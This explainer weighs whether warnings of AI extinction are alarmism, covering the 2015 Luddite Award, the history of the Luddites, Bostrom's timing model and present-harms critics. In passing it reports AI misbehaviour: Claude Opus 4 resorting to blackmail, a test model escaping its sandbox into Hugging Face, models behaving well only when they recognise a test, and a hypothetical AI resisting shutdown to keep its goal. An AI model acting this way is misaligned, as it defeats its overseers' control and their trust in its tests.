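# Are AI extinction warnings alarmism? The Luddite charge, the charge of self-interest, and how researchers answer

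## The warning, its critics and their labels

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that advanced systems could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Researchers call this an existential risk, a term that covers both human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Versions of the warning go back at least to the early 1950s, and well-known physicists, company founders and AI researchers have repeated it since 2014. Critics have responded with arguments and also with labels, calling the people who give the warning Luddites, doomers, alarmists or profiteers of fear.

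### The 2015 Luddite Award

On 21 December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation, announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award and invited the public to pick the worst in an open online poll. One nominee was a group of "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, and ITIF (2015) named the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among them. This group won with 27 per cent of the vote. ITIF announced the result on 19 January 2016, describing the winners as a "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries who stirred fear and hysteria".

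In a passage that Gizmodo quoted from the prize's nomination report, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, allowed that people could debate whether machines would ever become fully autonomous, but put that future "more like a century than a decade" away. He feared that continued alarm would dry up funding for AI research, except for research on how to control AI. He saw faster AI development as the way to more jobs and higher wages.

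In the announcement, Atkinson also said of Musk and Hawking, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," and called them pioneers of science and technology. ITIF faulted them for giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite mood. Atkinson told the technology site CNET, in a remark ITIF reproduced, that Musk was "the antithesis of a Luddite" and that people could reasonably ask for safe AI, but he objected to the tone. A year earlier, according to ITIF, voters had given the first Luddite Award to the states that stopped Musk's car company, Tesla, from selling vehicles there.

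The concession did not travel as well as the label. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, covered the result for *The Independent* under a headline in which the two men "win 'Luddite of the Year' award"; readers had to go on to the next line to learn that ITIF did not think them Luddites. (Bolton also wrote that ITIF had not named the pair as nominees. Its December release did name them.)

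Communication researchers call this a frame, a way of presenting an issue that makes some causes, judgements and remedies stand out over others. Much of the framing here came from listing the alarmists with the other nominees, which included states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, a paper industry that opposed electronic labelling, and cities and states that banned red-light cameras. In that list, the cause of the trouble is what ITIF called "bad ideas", the judgement is that somebody is standing in the way of higher living standards, and the remedy is "an attitude of risk-taking and faith in the future". A reader can absorb all of this without asking whether a very capable machine would be hard to control. Atkinson's estimate of a century does bear on that question, but the word "Luddite" makes his forecast neither more nor less accurate.

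Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark replied within three days, before the vote had closed. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which was founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Their reply, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015), addressed ITIF's claims one at a time.

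They answered the charge of Luddism by pointing to the thousands of AI researchers who had signed two open letters, one supporting beneficial AI and one opposing offensive autonomous weapons. They added that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of computer science and of control theory, had raised the same worry. If such people, along with Musk and Bill Gates, were Luddites, they argued, "the word has lost its meaning". They wrote that the aim was to keep AI research going by ensuring that its results stayed beneficial, and cited $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation for such work.

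ITIF had also nominated the campaign to ban "killer robots". Russell and Tegmark compared the signatories to the biologists and chemists who backed the bans on biological and chemical weapons, after which both sciences continued to flourish. ITIF also considered long-term safety research unnecessary and bad for funding. Russell and Tegmark replied that AI researchers surveyed gave arrival dates for superhuman AI ranging from "not very far off" to never, that the hardest questions might take decades to solve, and that a conspicuous failure of control could itself damage public confidence and slow the field. Funding had meanwhile grown, and OpenAI, which Musk had just co-founded, had announced a billion dollars in funding.

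This reply shows that some people who worry about AI do not dislike technology. It doesn't show that the worry is correct, since distinguished people can share a mistake. Part of the reply is also out of date. In 2015 Russell and Tegmark wrote that their movement did not want to slow AI research. But in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, and halt advocates now want to stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who ask for delay need a different defence against the Luddite charge.

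### The argument in brief

The case for extinction risk starts from an ordinary engineering problem. Developers give an AI system an objective, or train it until its behaviour looks right, and either way it may end up pursuing something they did not intend. When the system is weak, they notice, switch it off and try again. This may not work when the system is more capable than they are. It could act faster than they can follow, and it could foresee and work around their attempts to correct it, because a shutdown or a rewrite would keep it from its objective. It would not need malice to endanger humans, who depend on land, energy and food that it might put to other uses. If it held enough power, the outcome could be extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Critics dispute most of these steps, and dispute even more strongly how soon, if ever, such a system will exist.

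In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) thought that machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they began to think, and that people should then expect them to take control. According to *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), an article sceptical of more recent predictions, Turing called the prospect "remote" though "not astronomically remote", and expected it within a thousand years if it came at all.

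*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) supplied the part about objectives. It began by rejecting the popular belief that machines can produce only what people put into them. Draughts programs that learned from their own games could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener's main concern was speed. If a machine works faster than people can gather information, their criticism of what it does may come after the damage. Wiener compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and might drown while searching the library for the spell that stops it. Other examples were a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner is bankrupt, and a military machine, trained on war games, that wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once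 it is running, they need to be certain beforehand that the goal they gave it is what they truly want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

The modern extinction argument assumes a more capable machine than Wiener's argument did. His bottle factory example requires only a fast machine with a narrow skill, and he expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time. A superintelligence would have closed that gap. Wiener's article is also hard to cite as evidence that the worry has nothing to do with caution about pace, because it attacks the "naive assumption" that faster use of new powers is always better.

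### The Luddites, and how their name became an insult

The original Luddites were skilled textile workers, most of them in the English Midlands and North. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, dates their activity from March 1811 to April 1817. They took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who supposedly smashed a knitting frame after being reprimanded and who almost certainly never existed. In Nottinghamshire they objected to wide frames that made cheap material for cut-and-sewn stockings, and to employers who hired "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, faced machines that needed far less skill. War had closed export markets and food was expensive, but machines were the grievance that workers could act on directly.

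The machines were not always new, either. Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* points out that the stocking frame was more than two centuries old. Binfield says in the article that the Luddites "were totally fine with machines" as long as the workers running them were properly trained and decently paid and the goods were well made.

Other historians are less sympathetic to the Luddites. Richard Jones, in History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*, agrees that they had no objection to machinery as such, but sees a group defending its "relatively privileged" position at the expense of everyone else, much as the guilds had done. The new machines made cloth cheaper and freed workers for other industries, and Jones does not regret that the movement failed. The movement was also violent. Between 130 and 150 men attacked Rawfolds Mill in April 1812, and later that month four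 men ambushed and fatally wounded the mill owner William Horsfall. Seventeen men were hanged the following January after a special court at York sentenced them.

On either reading, the quarrel was over wages, status and the quality of goods. The comparison is therefore fair to raise about AI and jobs, where a critic can ask who gains from the machine and who loses. It fits extinction badly, because the Nottingham Luddites did not think that knitting frames might wipe out humanity.

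The Luddites got a bad name early. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, told NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) that prosecutors cast them as misguided vandals and that business interests soon found the term useful. Yet for over a century the word stayed rare and referred only to the events of the 1810s. The word history *Luddite* (2025) dates its wider sense to the late 1940s. The first example it gives is from February 1947, when the newspaper columnist George Sokolsky wrote that he was not suggesting "a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy", only more regard for its social consequences. One of the earliest recorded uses in the wider sense therefore comes from a writer who was urging caution about a dangerous technology and denying that he was a Luddite.

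C. P. Snow, the scientist and novelist, brought the word "Luddite" into debates about culture in a 1959 lecture, part of which Cambridge University Press reprinted as *Intellectuals as natural Luddites* (2012). Snow complained that literary intellectuals had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, let alone accept it. Use of the word rose about 300-fold between 1960 and 2000 in Google's collection of scanned books, though errors in that collection make the exact figure unreliable. ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", according to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015). In June 2026 NPR reported that David Friedberg, an investor and White House adviser, had called the fear that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea". Some critics of the industry, including Merchant, now call themselves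 Luddites.

Binfield is right that the modern epithet "Luddite" is historically inaccurate, but that does not answer the criticism of the people it is aimed at. ITIF could have dropped the word and still complained that the warnings hold back a useful technology.

### "Doomer" and "techno-optimist"

The term "doomer" came from outside the AI debate. In the 2000s it circulated on internet forums whose members expected oil to run short and society to collapse. Around 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned it into a cartoon of a young man who had given up, on the model of "boomer". Because the word implied resignation, it is a poor description of the many people now called doomers who spend their careers trying to prevent the outcome they fear.

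The word "doomer" also covers very different beliefs. The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* says that many researchers, and even heads of AI laboratories, think extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think it is highly probable. It adds that real fatalism about AI is uncommon. People in the field often state their position as a p(doom), a personal probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, has given 10 to 20 per cent. Whether that makes him a doomer depends on who is using the word. The forum post *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"* recounts how its writer had taken the word to mean a p(doom) above about 80 per cent, then asked around at a party and got several other definitions.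 The post mainly objects that the label turns a belief, which evidence might change, into an identity, which people defend. Outsiders also use the label more often than the people it describes.

"Doomer" has also become a political term. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

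"Techno-optimist" is more popular with the people it describes. Scholars were criticising faith in technology as early as the 1980s, and the philosopher John Danaher surveys that literature. His *Techno-Optimism* defines the stance as the view that good prevails over bad and that technology plays a key part in making it so. In arguments about AI, the word usually refers to the narrower view that faster technical progress is on the whole the best way to improve human life. The best-known statement of that view is the investor Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) discusses its allusions to Filippo Marinetti's *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, which celebrated speed and machinery.

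"Doomer" and "techno-optimist" are therefore poor opposites. On Danaher's account, an optimist can believe both that things are good and that a serious risk threatens them. Someone can expect and want AI to cure diseases and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten.

### Four charges

The labels combine complaints that need different kinds of evidence. A person's record can answer the charge of hostility to technology, which is why Atkinson withdrew that charge in Musk's case while still awarding the prize. Another complaint is that the warning is a false alarm because the danger is imaginary, too far off to matter, or much smaller than people fear, and no one's record can settle whether that is true.

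The charge of self-interest is that people who warn of extinction stand to gain money, influence or convenient rules. Critics have accused safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour the AI company Anthropic, whose early investors included two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep competitors out. Proving such a motive would not settle whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

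Critics also charge that the warning is a distraction. ITIF complained that alarm drew attention away from the benefits of AI. Other critics say talk of extinction draws attention and effort away from the damage AI already does through biased decisions, false information, job loss and surveillance. The two groups agree on little except that the extinction warning is unhelpful. ITIF wanted development to go faster, while the other critics often want tighter control of AI companies.

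### Turning points, 2014 to 2026

Resignations and mass statements over safety at leading AI companies have become more frequent since 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five notable ones between that year and September 2026.

- 2014: Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek publish a joint warning about advanced AI.
- 2015: Thousands of AI researchers sign the open letters on beneficial AI and autonomous weapons.
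- December 2015: Musk and others announce OpenAI, then a non-profit, with a billion dollars.
- January 2016: ITIF gives its Luddite Award to AI "alarmists".
- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google to speak freely about the risk.
- May 2023: Heads of AI laboratories sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction.
- October 2023: Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- May 2024: Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
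- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic's safeguards team with the warning that "the world is in peril".
- July 2026: More than 1,100 AI company employees ask Washington to back tools for pacing AI development.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic in a post that draws over 100 million views within days.

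## The case that the warnings repeat old fears of technology

Techno-optimists who reject the extinction warning often accept that the people giving it like technology. One is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) argues that human life has improved by almost every measure. In an extract published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he wrote that those who raised older alarms, such as overpopulation and pollution, "tended to be romantics and Luddites", while those who warn of high-tech dangers are often scientists and technologists. He thinks they are wrong, and that false alarms about the end of the world do harm. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar complaint in January 2026, saying that respected people had done damage with doomsday stories. He believes these stories scare off investment that would make AI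 safer and more useful.

Russell and Tegmark's 2015 defence does not answer this complaint, since people who like technology can still slow useful work with their warnings. Marc Andreessen tends to combine the charge that the warnings are hostile to technology with the charge that they do harm. His October 2023 manifesto opens with "We are being lied to" and treats worry about AI as part of a general resentment of technology. Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, answered, "I am a techno-optimist, too," and added that long-term optimism did not require anyone to ignore risks, as Fortune (2023) reported. His reply addresses the charge of hostility, but not the better techno-optimist arguments, which are about the harm the warnings do and whether anyone has good reason to believe them.

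### A record of false alarms

In *AI will save the world*, Andreessen (2023) argued that every important new technology, from electric light to the internet, had set off a moral panic, and that AI was now doing the same. According to Daily Maverick's *We're not all going to die*, he drew on the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper warnings about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, most of them amusing in hindsight.

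The psychologist Amy Orben studied this pattern in her 2020 paper *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. She cites an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, who in 1941 judged more than half of the children she had studied to be severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben describes a cycle of four stages. A new technology spreads and people start to worry about it, usually on behalf of the young. Politicians pass the question to scientists. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the previous technology, so they start from scratch. Before they reach a firm answer, people begin to worry about a newer technology, and the cycle restarts. Orben complains that good evidence arrives too late to guide policy. She does not conclude that the technologies were harmless, and the panics she studied were about children's wellbeing, not human extinction. Her work supports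 Andreessen's account of how worry spreads but is much less useful for judging whether a particular worry is true.

Pinker's example of the Y2K bug is better because the warnings came from experts. In the 1990s computer scientists warned that programs that stored years as two digits would fail when 1999 became 2000. People expected planes to fall from the sky and bank balances to vanish, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker points out that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems. He lists annihilation by AI among the threats that strike him as "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug". He also argues that false alarms can do serious harm. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the possibility of an Iraqi bomb was used to justify the invasion of 2003.

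The philosopher Émile P. Torres replied in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* that Pinker's own source on Y2K, a short *New York Times* article, described legitimate concerns as well as exaggerations. The article also said the repair work helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of September 2001. A warning that prompts repairs can look false afterwards. The unprepared countries Pinker cites are good evidence that repairs do not explain most of why Y2K did so little harm, but action did protect the ozone layer, which Pinker himself counts among the global problems the world has dealt with. Chemists warned that certain gases were destroying it, governments restricted the gases, and the layer began to recover. An archive of scares that now look funny leaves out such cases, along with the sound warnings about asbestos and leaded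 petrol, so nobody can use it to work out how often serious warnings come true.

Scott Alexander, who argued with Pinker in 2026 over failed predictions, had already complained on his blog Astral Codex Ten about people who reason that "I can think of one thing that didn't happen, therefore nothing happens". People once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, but that doesn't show whether AI is safe. Andreessen partly agrees, conceding that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic does not by itself prove there is nothing to fear.

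No one would be left to record that a warning of human extinction had come true, so every such warning in the historical record has failed or has not yet come true. Torres raises this problem in connection with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who calls it a fallacy to infer safety from the absence of past existential disasters.

Past panics about technology are still a fair reason to start out doubtful, but to go further, a critic needs reasons specific to AI. Pinker gives two. He thinks people who fear that AI will want power are confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolution gave to humans but engineers need not give to machines. He also finds it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe without testing it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, argues that engineers will make AI safe while they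 develop it, as they did with jet engines. The computer scientist Michael Littman once compared early safety work to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply to Littman that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI that needs them, and that researchers can already practise on existing AI systems. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) was harsher, calling Pinker's chapter on existential threats "jam-packed with bad scholarship". The usual answer to Pinker's first point is that the extinction argument does not require an AI to lust for power, only to have an objective that a shutdown would thwart. The history of radio and electric light has no bearing on whether this answer is right.

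### What a year's delay would cost

Andreessen wrote in the manifesto, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", as quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder*. He also wrote that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). The 404 Media article replied that Andreessen was fighting a straw man. That reply is less convincing now that there is an organised campaign to halt superintelligence. A halt would harm sick people by delaying whatever cures superintelligence might bring.

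Whether delaying AI would save lives overall depends on how many deaths the delay would cause and how much it would lower the chance of extinction. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose AI-driven medicine would prevent 10 million of the roughly 62 million deaths each year, and that a year's delay in AI would delay the medicine by a year. The delay would then lead to 10 million more deaths. Counting only the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive, it would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points, which is 10 million divided by 8.2 billion.

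| Assumption | Lives lost to the delay | Lives lost in an extinction | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents a sixth of deaths; only living people count | 10 million | 8.2 billion | 0.12 percentage points |
| AI prevents every death; only living people count | 62 million | 8.2 billion | 0.76 percentage points |
| AI prevents a sixth of deaths; 100 billion future people also count | 10 million | 108.2 billion | 0.009 percentage points |

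On these terms, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent can justify a year's delay if it removes just over a hundredth of that risk. If they put the risk below 0.12 per cent, they cannot justify the delay even if it removes the danger entirely. Andreessen can treat delay as pure loss because he has already decided that the danger is negligible.

If the delay does not reduce the risk, 10 million people die and nobody is saved. If it increases the risk by, say, a tenth of a percentage point, expected deaths rise by another 8.2 million, counting only people alive today. Counting future people means that a smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify the delay, but the delay must still reduce the risk. Philosophers also disagree about whether failing to bring a person into existence is a loss comparable to a death.

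Even an ethic that gives future people full weight does not favour delaying superintelligence for ever, because other dangers, such as nuclear war, continue during the delay and a good superintelligence might reduce them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this background risk with the risk of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with a human range of abilities. In the model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk. Binder was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

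The most developed version of the cost-of-delay argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to spread the extinction warning, above all with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He counts only people now alive and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without it. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

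The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent by the same reasoning. The figure also comes from comparing launching now with never launching. A person could accept a 90 per cent risk on those terms and still want to wait a year if waiting would reduce the risk to 80 per cent.

Bostrom deals with waiting in a separate model. People face a yearly death rate of *m*₀ (1 in 40) before the launch and *m*₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. Waiting is worthwhile only if *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) is greater than *m*₀ − *m*₁. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the model implies an immediate launch, because waiting reduces the risk too slowly. If safety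 work removes 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about eight months, and at 50 per cent it is about two and a half years. At 90 per cent it is only about 15 months, because the work is soon done. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about nine years.

Bostrom's formula probably gives waits that are too short, even on his other assumptions, because it uses a death rate of 1 in 40 a year, more than three times the real rate of about 1 in 130. The higher rate gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people now alive will die decades from now. It therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

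Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, which lengthens the best wait, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the wait, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers would have the actual system to test. He adds that the analysis alone does not support any policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances more abruptly once the pause ends. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, people will find the next warning harder to believe.

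Häggström was appalled, and objected in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom had left out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work had made them central. In 2003 Bostrom had shown that very long delays can be best when future people count and delay reduces existential risk. This time he had said he would leave future generations to later work, and when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he admitted that the later work "might never get done". Häggström also doubted that ordinary people have the preferences Bostrom's model assumes. He thought most would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a gamble.

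The objection about consent is strong, and no calculation of life expectancy resolves it. The omission of future people matters less than Häggström suggests, because the calculations above can favour delay even if they include only people now alive, provided that delay makes AI safer. Bostrom and the halt advocates disagree about whether it does, which is a question of engineering and politics.

### Whether talk of doom makes people give up

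Pinker says the greatest danger is that reasonable people will hear the warnings, conclude that nothing can be done and stop trying. "If humanity is screwed, why sacrifice anything to reduce potential risks?" he asks. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the world's future looks grim and that people should therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they love.

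Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran the survey, published fuller results in the journal *Futures* in 2015. About half of respondents agreed with that gloomy statement, and almost 80 per cent agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. At least a quarter must have agreed with both, so many people who want to look after their own evidently also want the world to change course. The survey covered threats to humanity in general, at one time. It cannot show that hearing warnings made anybody fatalistic, since gloomy people may find warnings easier to believe.

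Torres argues that fear can also motivate people, and reports having entered the field because of it. This is weak evidence, since people who make a career of studying a danger are those whom fear did not paralyse. Torres has a stronger case against Pinker's claim that few writers on technological risk think about the psychological effects. Bostrom wrote in one of the field's founding papers that the point was "not to wallow in gloom and doom", and others have since tried to spread what they call existential hope, a sense of how good the future could be.

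Pinker concedes that people's emotions "are irrelevant if the risks are real". Fatalism is a reason for researchers to warn carefully and to say what can be done, but it does not show that the risks are unreal.

### A claim that no evidence could count against

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work, object to the form of the doom argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very unlike human ones, and that once it is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

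A theory is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be wrong. Barnett and colleagues want a prediction about existing systems that could fail, rather than a hostile superintelligence as proof, and they say that Yudkowsky and Soares offer none. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk reveals little about what is going on inside them. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would allow for the possibility that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

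Barnett and colleagues think the bad behaviour of AI models also counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and they take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail and antisemitism are thoroughly human. If good behaviour is no evidence against a theory and any bad behaviour is evidence for it, no behaviour could count against the theory.

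They also reject the book's claim that engineers will get only one try at making methods developed on weak AI work on AI strong enough to win a fight with humanity. They expect a long period in between when AI systems, like Microsoft today, are hard to switch off but cannot take over the world. During that period, they argue, developers can find and correct faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

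Defenders of the warning answer that whether it can be falsified depends on which theory it is compared with. The warners made predictions that could be tested against those of people who expected AI to remain a narrow tool or take centuries. Some optimists also expect highly capable, independent AI but think it will stay friendly. They and the warners predict much the same observations until AI is strong enough to overpower humans. This is as much a problem for the optimists as for the warners, because today's polite chatbots don't favor either theory. The "human drives" explanation is also hard to refute, given how many things humans have done, and it is not very comforting. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that a single human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, just by having selfish preferences.

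Barnett and colleagues are right that the warners should say in advance what would change their minds. One relevant kind of evidence is how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Häggström points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that current models are beginning to show situational awareness, an understanding of what they are and of their circumstances. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test, and the more often that happens, the less reassuring good test results are. If models behaved the same way whether or not they thought they were being watched, and continued to do so as they became more capable, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be harder to defend.

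A similar complaint applies to p(doom), the probability a person assigns to extinction by AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who found in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same parish records could check his figure, but no such records exist for extinction by AI. This counts most heavily against people who are nearly certain of doom, though it also applies to those who put the risk at one in a million.

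Pinker goes further in remarks published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, where he calls the argument for doom a chain of dubious assumptions that "exponentiates our ignorance with each link". Long chains do deserve suspicion. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 33 per cent. With ten such steps, the probability falls to about 11 per cent, which is much too low to support the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book but close to Hinton's lower figure.

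## The case that talk of extinction hides present harms

Pinker, Andreessen and the founders of Mechanize defend AI against people who fear it. Other critics, including Timnit Gebru, think that both sides exaggerate what AI can do and ignore what companies are doing with it. Gebru is a computer scientist who once worked at Google and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), an interview with the journalist Gil Duran, she said that promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse share the message that AI will save humanity if the right people control it and destroy humanity if they don't. She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change. She said he replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could.

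### Against boosters and doomers alike

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, told KQED that AI "boosters" and "doomers" are two sides of the same coin. According to netwars' *The AI Con* (2025), their book argues that visions of an automated hellscape and of a world run by a kindly machine both leave out the damage AI does now. The book also covers the water, energy and labour that data centres consume. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, Bender and Hanna write that people who care about humanity's future ought to be building political support for cutting carbon emissions, but that they instead see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models".

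The complaint became more prominent in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), Natasha Lennard argued that talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, and that it hardly matters whether the executives believe what they say. She likens such talk to a religious story in which a threshold approaches, with destruction or salvation beyond it. That story leaves out data centres, military AI and the fortunes that executives are making.

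*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) makes the related complaint that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. This is the critics' best point. Treating AI as inevitable hides the fact that people decide to build gas-fired data centres and sell targeting systems to armies, and that they can be asked to stop. As an example, the technology journalist Paris Marx says in Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026) that companies that wanted to look like climate leaders around 2020 have dropped their targets, and that some that could not connect data centres to the electricity grid are building gas plants on site. But the criticism applies much more to the executives than to halt advocates, who say that people can choose not to build superintelligence at all.

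In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published in The New World, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepted that Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere. Hubinger, an Anthropic engineer, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 per cent or more, and Ball complained that no journalist seemed curious about how he had reached that number. Meanwhile, Ball argued, fraud, child abuse images, breaches of artists' copyright and political deepfakes needed urgent legislation.

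Ball also thinks the warnings put the blame in the wrong place. When a model OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly sealed environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, many reports said it had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Gebru made the same point to WIRED, in a passage that Moskovitz (2026) posted on the social network Mastodon. She asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" and said that when a bridge falls, people ask who built it so flimsily.

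OpenAI was responsible. But unlike a bridge, this model found a way round its confinement, so investigators need to understand the model as well as the company. Ball says the operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". People who warn of extinction fear this sort of lapse with a much more capable system.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider a more general version of the critics' view. In this version, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or badly informed, so society should work on those failings and spend little on scenarios of AI takeover. They reply that somebody may first have to study the worst scenarios to learn which human errors are most important to prevent.

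### The distraction argument, step by step

Critics usually make the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces. Nature's editors made it in a 2023 editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as two premises and a conclusion.

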